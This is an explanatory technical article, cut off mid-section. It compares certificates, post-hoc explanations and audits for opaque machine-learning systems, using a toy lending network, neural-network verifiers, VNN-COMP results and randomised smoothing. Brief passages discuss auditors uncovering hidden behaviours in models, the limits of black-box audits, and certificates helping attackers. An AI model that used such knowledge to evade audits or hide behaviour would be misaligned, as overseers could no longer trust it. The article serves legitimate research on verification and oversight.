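# Certifying, explaining and auditing opaque machine-learning systems: what each guarantees and where the guarantees stop

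## Three ways to justify trust in an opaque system

Machine-learning systems help to decide who gets a loan, which job applicant gets an interview and when a car brakes. Many of these systems are opaque, either because people cannot understand their decisions by reading the code and parameters or because the organisation that owns them keeps both secret. People use three practices to justify trust in such systems. A certificate proves or bounds some property of the system. A post-hoc explanation gives an account of a decision after the system has made it. An audit gathers evidence about the system or the organisation behind it. The three rest on different assumptions and support different conclusions, and much of the trouble in this field comes from using one to support a conclusion that requires another.

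### Complexity and secrecy

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules and an inspector can read them. A machine-learning model gets its rules from data. The most common kind, the neural network, consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and sends a value to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. A large network has billions of weights, and an inspector cannot read a rule from any one of them. Training is also hard to follow. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of a network's predictions from the opacity of its learning process, and links the opacity of learning to traits that networks share with complex natural systems, such as sensitivity to small differences in starting conditions.

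Secrecy is a separate obstacle. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. The firm cited a trade secret and would not tell her how it had reached the rating. The case went to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. According to the court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer has a right to an explanation that lets her understand and challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm would not satisfy that right, because a formula is not a concise and intelligible explanation. A provider (the organisation that builds or operates the system) can therefore disclose the whole algorithm without making it any less complex.

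Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, treats opacity as a relation between a system and a person, which is useful because a credit model may be opaque to the applicant but clear to the bank. He calls opacity "shallow" when the institution could find out the reasons for a decision but does not share them, and disclosure removes only this kind. Opacity is "standard" when the experts do not know the reasons either, and "deep" when they could not understand the system even with their best efforts.

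Researchers disagree about how much of the rest is permanent. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside language models, long aimed at a full account of their mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work that can help safety within 6 to 18 months. Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. His preliminary estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is that roughly 90% of the units he counts have one main job and only 2 to 4% are still not understood. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one job. In the companion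 paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find neurons sparse, concisely describable and predictable. Shone and Dunlap (2026) add some practical support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they found that single neurons help an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in models that have been trained further.

Even if Cammarata is right, a person who knows what each neuron detects must still work out what millions of them do together on an input that nobody has tried, and an outsider without the weights cannot begin. Parts that people can understand would make certifying, explaining and auditing easier, but would not replace them.

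### Certificates, explanations and audits

A certificate establishes that a system has a precisely defined property, either by proof or by a statistical bound with stated confidence. For example, a lender could prove that its model approves every applicant whose income and savings scores are both within 0.1 of a given applicant's. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) defines a certificate as a sequence of constraints on the neurons, one for each layer, which together establish a single property. A network with three verified properties therefore has three certificates, and these do not establish any other property.

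A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision that the model itself or a separate procedure produces after training. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved them if their savings score had been 0.6 instead of 0.3. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation when it proposed telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

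In an audit, someone other than a system's builders systematically examines the system or its provider against a stated question or standard. For example, a regulator might send a lender's model ten thousand test applications to check whether men and women with the same finances get the same answer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls auditors hired by the provider "external" and others, such as regulators and journalists, "third-party".

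"Certification" has two senses. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of methods, uses the word for techniques that provide provable guarantees about a network's individual decisions. Engineers and lawyers usually mean an institution's act. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as a procedure in which a third party gives written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. Tambon and colleagues found no method of that kind for machine-learning software, although researchers had by then been proving properties of neural networks for several years. From here on, "certificate" means only the mathematical proof or bound, and "formal approval" means the institution's act.

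*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set an acceptable probability of failure, much as aviation rules allow a flight-control function no more than one failure in a billion hours of operation. A statistical test would then estimate whether a model stays under that limit. This has the advantage of separating the value judgement from the measurement, since the authority is responsible for setting the limit and the test is only used to check whether the model meets it.

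### Five questions to ask of any guarantee

Anyone who relies on a guarantee needs to know which property it covers, which inputs it applies to, what assumptions it depends on, how much confidence it provides, and whether it still holds if the provider is trying to deceive.

Levy and Perl propose a way to bound the probability that a small random disturbance of the input makes a model err. It covers disturbances up to a fixed size, around examples that the tester draws at random from the category of interest. The method assumes that the model's confidence in its best wrong answer follows a bell curve under such disturbances, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, though Levy and Perl concede that this does not hold everywhere. The statistical confidence in the result comes from a standard inequality that limits how far a sample average can stray from the true average. The method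 covers accidental faults, not deliberate attacks. Levy and Perl call the resulting bound on the failure rate "definitive", which is fair only if one accepts these assumptions and limits.

Explanations are weakest at showing whether they are honest. In the Austrian case, the national court saw clear indications that the information Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer was false, according to the judgment published on the legal database BAILII. That information showed very good credit standing, but the profiling used against her had rated her a bad risk even for €10 a month. She could not have discovered the discrepancy from the explanation alone.

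How much trust an audit justifies depends on how deep the auditor goes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks or months, at a cost of perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, and largely accepts the company's statements as true. The lower two levels can catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch fraud. The third should catch most deliberate concealment, and the fourth is meant to be reliable even if the company takes every chance to cheat. Brundage and colleagues judged neither the third nor the fourth level feasible yet when they wrote.

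The typical answers look like this:

| Question | Certificate | Post-hoc explanation | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which property? | One exact mathematical statement | The reasons for a decision, often loosely defined | Whatever the question or standard names |
| Over which inputs? | Every input in a set region, or random draws from a stated source | Usually one case | The cases and records the auditor examined |
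| Under which assumptions? | The analysed model is the one in use; any samples are representative | The account is faithful: it reflects what the model actually computes | The access and records are genuine; the tested model is the one in use |
| With what confidence? | Certainty for a proof, a stated probability for a bound | Seldom any figure | Statistical for tests, otherwise the auditor's judgement |
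| Against whom? | Anyone, if outsiders can check the proof, but only for the analysed model | An honest provider | From an honest provider to a deceptive one, depending on access |

### A lending network small enough to check by hand

Real networks are too large to follow with a pencil, so a toy one helps. An applicant has an income score a and a savings score b, neither of them negative. The network computes

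s = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b)

and approves the loan if s is at least 1. ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", is a function that leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Networks need some such bend between their layers, because otherwise all the layers together would amount to one weighted sum. The network has two neurons in its middle layer. One gives income and savings the weights 1 and 1, the other gives them 1 and −1, and the output adds the two neurons' values with a weight of 1 each.

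For the applicant with scores (0.8, 0.4), the neurons produce 1.2 and 0.4, the sum is 1.6, and the network approves. In general, when income a is at least as high as savings b, the sum is (a + b) + (a − b) = 2a. When savings are higher, the second neuron outputs zero and the sum is a + b. The formula s = a + max(a, b) covers both cases.

The gradient of the network at a point lists the rates at which the output changes as each input changes. For the applicant (0.8, 0.4) it is (2, 0), so a small rise in income raises the score by twice that amount, and a small rise in savings does nothing. For the applicant (0.4, 0.8) it is (1, 1). Where the two scores are equal, the function has a kink and no single gradient. A gradient therefore gives only local information. The first applicant's gradient does not show how much savings matter to the second, whose score would drop from 1.2 to 0.8, a refusal,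 if the savings vanished.

The network is so small that its whole policy fits in one sentence. It approves anyone whose income score is at least 0.5 or whose two scores add up to at least 1. This policy may not be a good one. An applicant with scores of (0.5, 0) gets the loan, but one with (0.45, 0.5), who earns slightly less and has far more saved, does not. Someone could prove things about this network and explain its decisions correctly, and still think it lends to the wrong people.

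### What an auditor may see

Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs and see outputs. The auditor could fix the income score at 0.8, try savings scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, get 1.6 every time, and wrongly conclude that the lender ignores savings. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights, gradients and internal activity. The auditor would then see that savings enter both neurons and that the output must change once the savings score exceeds the income score. A finer grid of queries would also reveal this for two inputs, but no grid is fine enough for hundreds of inputs.

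Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) add two categories in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Grey-box access covers the many levels between black-box and white-box access, such as seeing some internal values but not all. Outside-the-box access means information about how the provider built and uses the system, including training data, documentation and internal test results. An auditor with white-box access can run every test that black-box or grey-box access allows, and more. Black-box access is enough for test sets and trial-and-error attacks, but attacks that follow the gradient require access to the internals. Auditors can't check the training data by looking at the weights alone.

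Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have, because query results clearly come from the system being audited, the provider reveals no code, and the same test works when the model inside changes. They agree that such access is not always sufficient, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the latter's title suggests, and mostly about what to demand beyond the minimum. The case for looking inside language models has recently become stronger. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves outside readers less reasoning to check.

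An auditor can measure some properties, though, from decisions alone. One is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions. Suppose four applicants from group X have the scores (0.8, 0.4), (0.6, 0.2), (0.3, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.3). The toy network gives them 1.6, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.8, and approves three of the four, or 75%. Four applicants from group Y have (0.5, 0.1), (0.4, 0.5), (0.3, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.7). They get 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.4, and the network approves two, or 50%. The gap is 25 percentage points, although group membership is not an input to the network. If the third applicant in group Y had a savings score of 0.7 instead of 0.6, the network would approve that loan too and the gap would be zero, with every weight unchanged. The gap thus depends on the population as well as the model, so a measurement on last year's applicants may not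 hold for this year's. The gap also takes no account of who would have repaid.

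## Proving bounds on a neural network's output

The toy lender approves the applicant whose income score is 0.8 and whose savings score is 0.4. Suppose each of those scores may be off by as much as 0.25. Queries alone could miss a refusal between two tested applications. A verifier, a program that searches for proofs about networks, covers every application in that range at once. It computes a lower bound on the lending score across the range and certifies the approval if that bound is at least 1.

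### Local robustness, soundness and completeness

Let F(x) be the decision on an input x. F is locally robust at x with radius ε if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for a distance, which can be defined in several ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single input, so the region around x is a box. The condition "each score may move by 0.25" uses this distance. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, so the region is a disc or a ball. The exact radius at x is the distance from x to the nearest inputs with a different decision. A certified radius can be smaller than the exact radius but never larger.

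A person can find the exact radius for the toy network. The score is a + max(a, b), which is never below 2a. If each input can move by ε, income can drop to 0.8 − ε and the score to 1.6 − 2ε, which is at least 1 as long as ε is at most 0.3. The exact L∞ radius is therefore 0.3, and a perfect verifier would certify the approval at ε = 0.25.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. Soundness is more important because certifying a false property is dangerous, while often giving up only makes a verifier less useful. Some tools give up soundness on purpose. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples a network's inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if none of the outputs it finds violates it. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence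 but unsound.

### Why exact answers are expensive

A ReLU neuron is either on, passing its value along, or off, outputting zero. Fixing which neurons are on makes the whole network a linear function, and the minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to find. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, too many to check one by one.

A clever verifier can avoid checking most of these patterns in many cases, but probably not in all, because deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. A proposed violation can be checked quickly, but a fast general method for finding violations would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof turns 3-SAT puzzles into networks. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means setting variables to true or false so that every clause, such as "x or not-y or z", is true.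 With true written as 1 and false as 0, the neuron ReLU(1 − x − (1 − y) − z) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. The sum of all these outputs can reach zero only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that could always determine quickly whether the sum stays above zero could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

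Researchers use such networks to test verifiers because they know the right answers in advance. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on 100 of them, each with up to 100 variables. Half have a solution and half don't. Three tools got all 100 right. PyRAT found all 50 solutions but proved that none existed in only 9 of the other 50 cases. Such a proof is harder because it has to exclude every input, while a single input is enough for a counterexample.

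### Intervals, lines and splitting

Interval propagation, the sound method that needs the least computation, carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the network layer by layer. In the toy case, income lies between 0.55 and 1.05 and savings between 0.15 and 0.65. The sum a + b then lies between 0.70 and 1.70, and the difference a − b between −0.10 and 0.90. After the ReLUs, the first neuron lies between 0.70 and 1.70 and the second between 0 and 0.90. The method therefore proves only that the score is at least 0.70, which is too low to certify the approval, although the true minimum is 1.10. The bound is loose because the method treats the two neurons as independent, when both depend on the same applicant's income and savings. The first neuron reaches its minimum when savings are 0.15 and the second when savings are at least as high as income, and no applicant meets both conditions.

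Linear bound propagation keeps track of this connection. The best-known version, CROWN, encloses each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines and substitutes backwards from the output until it has a bound in terms of the inputs alone. Here the first neuron is always on, so it simply equals a + b. The second may be on or off. From below, any line α(a − b) with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays under the ReLU, so

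s ≥ (a + b) + α(a − b) = (1 + α)a + (1 − α)b.

The right-hand side is smallest when income is 0.55 and savings are 0.15, where it equals 0.70 + 0.40α. A slope of α = 0 gives a lower bound of 0.70, no better than intervals. A slope of α = 1 gives 1.10, which certifies the approval and is also the exact minimum. For the upper bound, the line joining the two ends of the ReLU over its interval has slope 0.9. It gives an upper bound of 2.15 on the score, compared with 2.60 from intervals and an exact maximum of 2.10.

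The choice of slope decided whether the proof succeeded. CROWN usually takes slope 1 if the neuron's interval reaches further above zero than below, and slope 0 otherwise. That rule works here, but in a deep network the best slope for one neuron depends on the weights that follow it and on the slopes of the other neurons, so no simple rule always finds it. An extension called α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time and the result will still be sound.

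Branch and bound splits uncertain neurons into cases. If a − b is at least zero, the second neuron is on and the score is 2a, which is at least 1.10. If a − b is at most zero, the neuron is off and the score is a + b, which could be as low as 0.70 over the whole box. But in this case savings are at least as high as income, which is at least 0.55, so the score is again at least 1.10. Unless the verifier uses that extra condition, the split does not improve the bound. A further extension, β-CROWN, builds the condition into the linear bound. Adding β(a − b) for any β ≥ 0 cannot raise the expression when a − b is at most zero, so (a + b) + β(a − b) is still a valid lower bound on the score. With β = 1 this is 2a, and the minimum is 1.10.

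If a case remains undecided, the verifier splits another neuron. Once every neuron is fixed, the network is linear, so the method is complete for ReLU networks, but it may have to check as many as 2ⁿ cases for n uncertain neurons. Tight bounds reduce that number because a case decided early needs no further splitting. For networks with few inputs, some tools split the input box instead.

| Method | Lower bound on s when scores move by 0.25 | Largest L∞ radius certified |
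|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Linear bound, slope 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Linear bound, slope 1 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| Splitting on the uncertain ReLU | 1.10 | 0.30 |

All four rows describe the same network and applicant, so a small certified radius may mean that the decision is fragile or only that the verifier was imprecise.

### Lipschitz certificates

Another approach uses a Lipschitz constant instead of a search. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the distance its input moves. If a network approves when f(x) is positive and refuses when it is negative, the decision cannot change within a distance |f(x)|/K of x. Once K is known, computing a certificate takes one run of the network and one division.

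In the toy network, f is s − 1, and the score never changes by more than twice the L2 distance, so K = 2. The applicant at (0.8, 0.4) has a margin of 0.6 and a certified L2 radius of 0.3, which is exactly the distance to the nearest refusal. The applicant at (0.4, 0.8) has a margin of 0.2 and a certified radius of 0.1, although the nearest refusal is about 0.14 away. The certified radius is too small here because K is set by the steepest part of the function, and the score changes more slowly in this region.

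The constant also supports a guarantee about all inputs. Ordinary robustness cannot hold everywhere unless the classifier gives every applicant the same decision, because otherwise there are always applicants just on either side of the threshold. But suppose the lender approves scores of 1.1 or above, refuses scores below 0.9 and sends everyone in between to a human. The scores of two applicants 0.1 apart differ by at most 0.2, so the network never approves one and refuses the other.

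The usual way to find K for a deep network is to multiply the constants of its layers, but the result can be far too large. For example, one layer might multiply its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer might do the reverse. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but each layer has constant 10 and the product is 100. The certified radius would then be a hundredth of what it should be. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching or shrinking them in any direction, so their constants are exactly 1.

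In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built image classifiers from such matrices at a much larger scale than before. An ordinary training step would make a matrix slightly non-orthogonal, so they moved along the set of orthogonal matrices and corrected the accumulated error once per pass through the data. They also replaced convolutions, the sliding filters that most image networks use, with shifts, because they proved that a filter on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. They measured success by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate at the stated radius.

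| Test images | Parameters | L2 radius | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 256 million | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic training images added | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 256 million | 36/255 | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
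| ImageNet | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The best earlier Lipschitz model in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2% on ImageNet at radius 1, so this is real progress. The lead is small at the smaller radius, where a competing 86-million-parameter model trained with synthetic images reached 40.7%. The guarantee also sacrifices much accuracy, because the model that offers it at radius 1 misclassifies 59% of unaltered images. The radius is also small. If an attacker spreads an L2 change of 1 evenly over the roughly 150,000 numbers in a standard 224-by-224 colour image, each number moves by less than one of its 255 brightness steps, though the same change concentrated on one pixel could alter it completely.

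### What verifiers achieve in competition

LipNeXt can be certified with little computation because its designers chose the architecture for that purpose. VNN-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify networks built by other people. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark, or family of tasks, gets 100.

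The 2025 edition had 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones, which fewer than half of the participants had voted to include in the regular track. Seven tools completed the regular track's 2,699 tasks:

| Tool | Score | Solved | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 124 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 257 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 607 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 825 | 2 |
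| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 1,598 | 0 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 1,103 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 1,205 | 55 |

"No answer" covers timeouts, crashes, inconclusive results and benchmarks that a tool did not enter. "Wrong" includes claims of a violation without a valid counterexample.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the methods described above and runs them on graphics processors. It won again in 2026, when the regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks and 3,373 tasks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It solved 3,164 tasks and received one penalty. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 3,108 solved and no penalties. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

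The results of SuperSimple, another newcomer in 2026, show how much splitting contributes. This deliberately basic tool searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds with optimised slopes, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. It proved 120 properties on a malware-detection benchmark, where the winner proved 121, but none on CIFAR-100, where the winner proved 127, though the designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark had removed the images that basic CROWN could certify.

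The largest network in either year was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image, and α,β-CROWN proved all of them in 2026. But size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. That year α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties of two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

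Training for robustness makes proofs easier, but verification can still take a long time. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that rewards tight bounds, then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, or 5%. For one CIFAR-10 network, it ran out of time on 14%.

A task can also be scored as solved when the tool's proof is wrong. Nobody knows the right answer for most tasks, so the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a counterexample. On the vision transformers in 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner, and got full marks. The benchmark's designers had already removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT may have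 found a better method or it may have a bug, and the score does not show which. The α,β-CROWN team built a separate benchmark to catch such errors by hiding a counterexample in every property. In 2025 CORA reported proofs for 18 of its 50 false properties and NeuralSAT for 12. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues suggest requiring tools to output a proof that an independent program can check.

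### When rounding breaks a proof

The bounds above hold for real numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the next number the format can hold is 100,000,008. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, and different chips and software libraries add in different orders.

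Rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic can break a certificate by making a lower bound slightly too high. Suppose a loan is approved when its score is at least 1.00, the true lower bound on the score is 0.996, and the machine keeps two decimals. Ordinary rounding turns the bound into 1.00, and the verifier certifies an approval that may not hold. The standard remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up at each step. The bound becomes 0.99, so the verifier does not certify the approval. Outward rounding makes the bounds somewhat less precise but keeps them valid.

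A proof about a network with exact arithmetic doesn't strictly apply to the one that runs on the bank's computer, which rounds at every neuron. A careful verifier adds an allowance for the largest rounding error the deployed network could make, which requires knowing how that network does its arithmetic. In their 2026 description, PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness only for calculations on ordinary processors, not on the graphics processors that make the leading tools fast.

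These errors are tiny and matter only close to a boundary, but verifiers often work there because a search for counterexamples tends to stop just after crossing it. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the 2025 competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance raised the number of wrong answers from 62 to 495. SobolBox accounted for most of the increase, but NNV's wrong answers also rose from 0 to 19 and CORA's from 2 to 20. Strict scoring had given CORA and NeuralSAT full marks for their 30 false proofs on the benchmark with hidden counterexamples.

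In 2026 the organisers fixed one software version for replaying counterexamples and required the input to meet the property's conditions exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use that counterexample to penalise a rival's proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that this makes borderline cases reproducible but does not settle which answer is right. A user who needs certainty can avoid the issue by asking the verifier to prove the property with a margin, for instance that the score stays above 1.001.

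### Robust decisions can still be wrong

Even a flawless proof of local robustness does not show that the model's decision is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have encouraged people to forget this. A certified radius bounds the distance to the nearest input that the model puts in a different class, but papers often present it as a distance within which no attack exists. The two are the same only if the model classified the original input correctly and nobody had already tampered with that input.

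Suppose an applicant's true scores are (0.3, 0.2). The toy network would output 0.6 and refuse her. She forges her documents to change the scores to (0.8, 0.4), and the network approves her. The verifier certifies this approval with a radius of 0.3, exactly as it would for an honest applicant with the same scores. In the extreme case, a classifier that approves everyone is robust at every input and radius, but useless. Cullen and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell from the existence of a certificate whether someone has attacked the input. They add that certificates can help attackers, who can use the radius to rule out places to search, and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. That advice conflicts with the hope that outsiders could check a provider's certificates for themselves.

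Certified accuracy answers part of the objection. It counts an image only if the model's prediction is both certified and correct, so a constant classifier on ten equally common classes would score 10%. But calculating it requires test data with known answers, and it measures only average performance, so a bank can't use it to determine whether a particular certified decision is wrong.

A better reply, whose main point Cullen and colleagues concede, is that the decision stays the same if an attacker cannot move an input further than the certified radius. This holds for attacked inputs too, because distance is symmetric. If the input that arrives has a certified radius of 0.3 and the attacker moved it by less than that, the original input would have received the same decision. The forger succeeded only because she raised her income score by 0.5. Had the bank checked payslips well enough to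 keep any false score within 0.25 of the true one, the certificate would have shown that the honest application deserved the same answer under the lender's policy. The proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no list of known attacks can do.

The guarantee is therefore most useful when something outside the model limits how far an input can move, such as a sensor with a known maximum error or a document check, and much weaker when the limit is only a mathematical convenience. The usual certificates don't cover turning a photograph by a few degrees, which changes many pixels by large amounts even though a person sees the same object. Language raises a similar problem. For one VNN-COMP benchmark, the designers took questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, generated rewordings, converted them all to lists of numbers and drew a box around the results. In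 2025 α,β-CROWN proved that a small classifier gives every point the right label in 433 of 1,080 boxes, and found counterexamples in the other 647. Even for the 433, a user may write a rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

Verifiers can also prove properties more closely tied to correctness than local robustness is. The oldest benchmark in the competition, ACAS Xu, has 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its ten properties describe which advice is acceptable across ranges of flight situations, so a network that always gave the same advice would not automatically pass. When researchers first tried to verify these properties, some cases took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of about two minutes per case, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

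## Certificates from sampling

Randomised smoothing needs only a network's outputs, whereas a verifier needs its weights and has to handle every operation inside it. Smoothing adds random noise to the input many times, counts how often the network produces each output, and derives a robustness certificate from the counts. This takes a large number of runs, and there is a small chance that the certificate is false.

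### Adding noise and counting votes

The standard version comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. To classify an input x, add independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every number in x, run f on the result, and repeat. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose:

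g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Suppose f chooses class A with probability at least p, and p is above one half. Then g returns A for every input whose L2 distance from x is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9, this point is about 1.28, so the certified radius is about 0.64 when σ = 0.5.

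This certificate applies to the smoothed network g, not to the original network f, and the two can disagree. For example, the toy lending network refuses the applicant with scores (0.45, 0.5), giving an output of 0.95. With noise of σ = 0.5, it approves about 59% of the noisy copies, because many of them have an income score above 0.5 or high enough savings. The smoothed network therefore approves her, with a certified radius of about 0.12. An auditor with black-box access could compute such certificates without the provider's help, but they would apply to the lender's decisions only if the lender used the smoothed network.

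### Why nearby inputs get the same answer

When an attacker moves x by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too. The old and new clouds overlap, so f cannot give completely different answers on them. The proof bounds how much the answers can differ, given only that f returns A on a share p of the old cloud.

In the worst case, f withholds A at the points that are rare in the old cloud but common in the new one. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the ratio of new to old density depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it increases steadily in that direction. The worst possible f therefore has a straight boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result on the best way to tell two distributions apart. With such a boundary, A's share of the new cloud is

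Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

and any other f gives A at least as much. In the worked case, a shift of 0.3 leaves A with at least 75% of the votes. A shift of 0.64 could bring it down to 50%, where the guarantee ends.

The proof doesn't depend on the internals of f, so the method applies to networks of any size or architecture. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p and σ alone, because for any longer shift, some f gives the same vote at the original input but a different answer after the shift. A verifier that also used the network's internals might certify a larger radius.

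### How the number of samples limits the radius

Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so the procedure estimates it. It uses a first batch of 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then a second, larger batch to compute a lower confidence bound on that class's probability. The second batch has to be fresh because, if the class won the first partly by luck, reusing those votes would overstate its probability. If the bound is above one half, the procedure puts it into the formula for R. Otherwise, the procedure abstains.

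Even when all n votes go to the same class, the lower bound on that class's probability stays below 1. If the true probability is p, the chance that all n votes go to the class is pⁿ. Setting this equal to the allowed failure probability α gives a lower bound of α^(1/n). The radii below are for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Largest R if 90% of votes agree | Largest R if all votes agree |
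|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 1.91 |

A classifier that always returns A has an unlimited true radius, but 100,000 copies can certify a radius of only 1.91, and ten times as many would add less than 0.3. For an ordinary vote of 90%, using more than 10,000 copies barely increases the certified radius.

The failure probability α bounds the chance that an unrepresentative batch of samples produces a false certificate, a chance that no number of samples can reduce to zero. With α = 0.001, a bank that certified a million decisions would issue at most 1,000 false certificates on average. Hu and colleagues, who built the Lipschitz classifier LipNeXt, consider even this rate unsuitable for security-critical uses and argue that lowering it requires many more samples. The second point seems overstated, because when all votes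 agree, going from one failure in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many samples for the same radius, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy depended little on α.

The computing time per input is the greater obstacle. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, which took 110 seconds per image, so they certified only 500 images from the test set. Prediction without a certificate needs fewer copies. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can force an abstention without breaking the certificate by altering an input so that the vote is nearly tied.

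### Results on ImageNet

More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes images harder to recognise. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues got these results with a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, after training it on noisy images:

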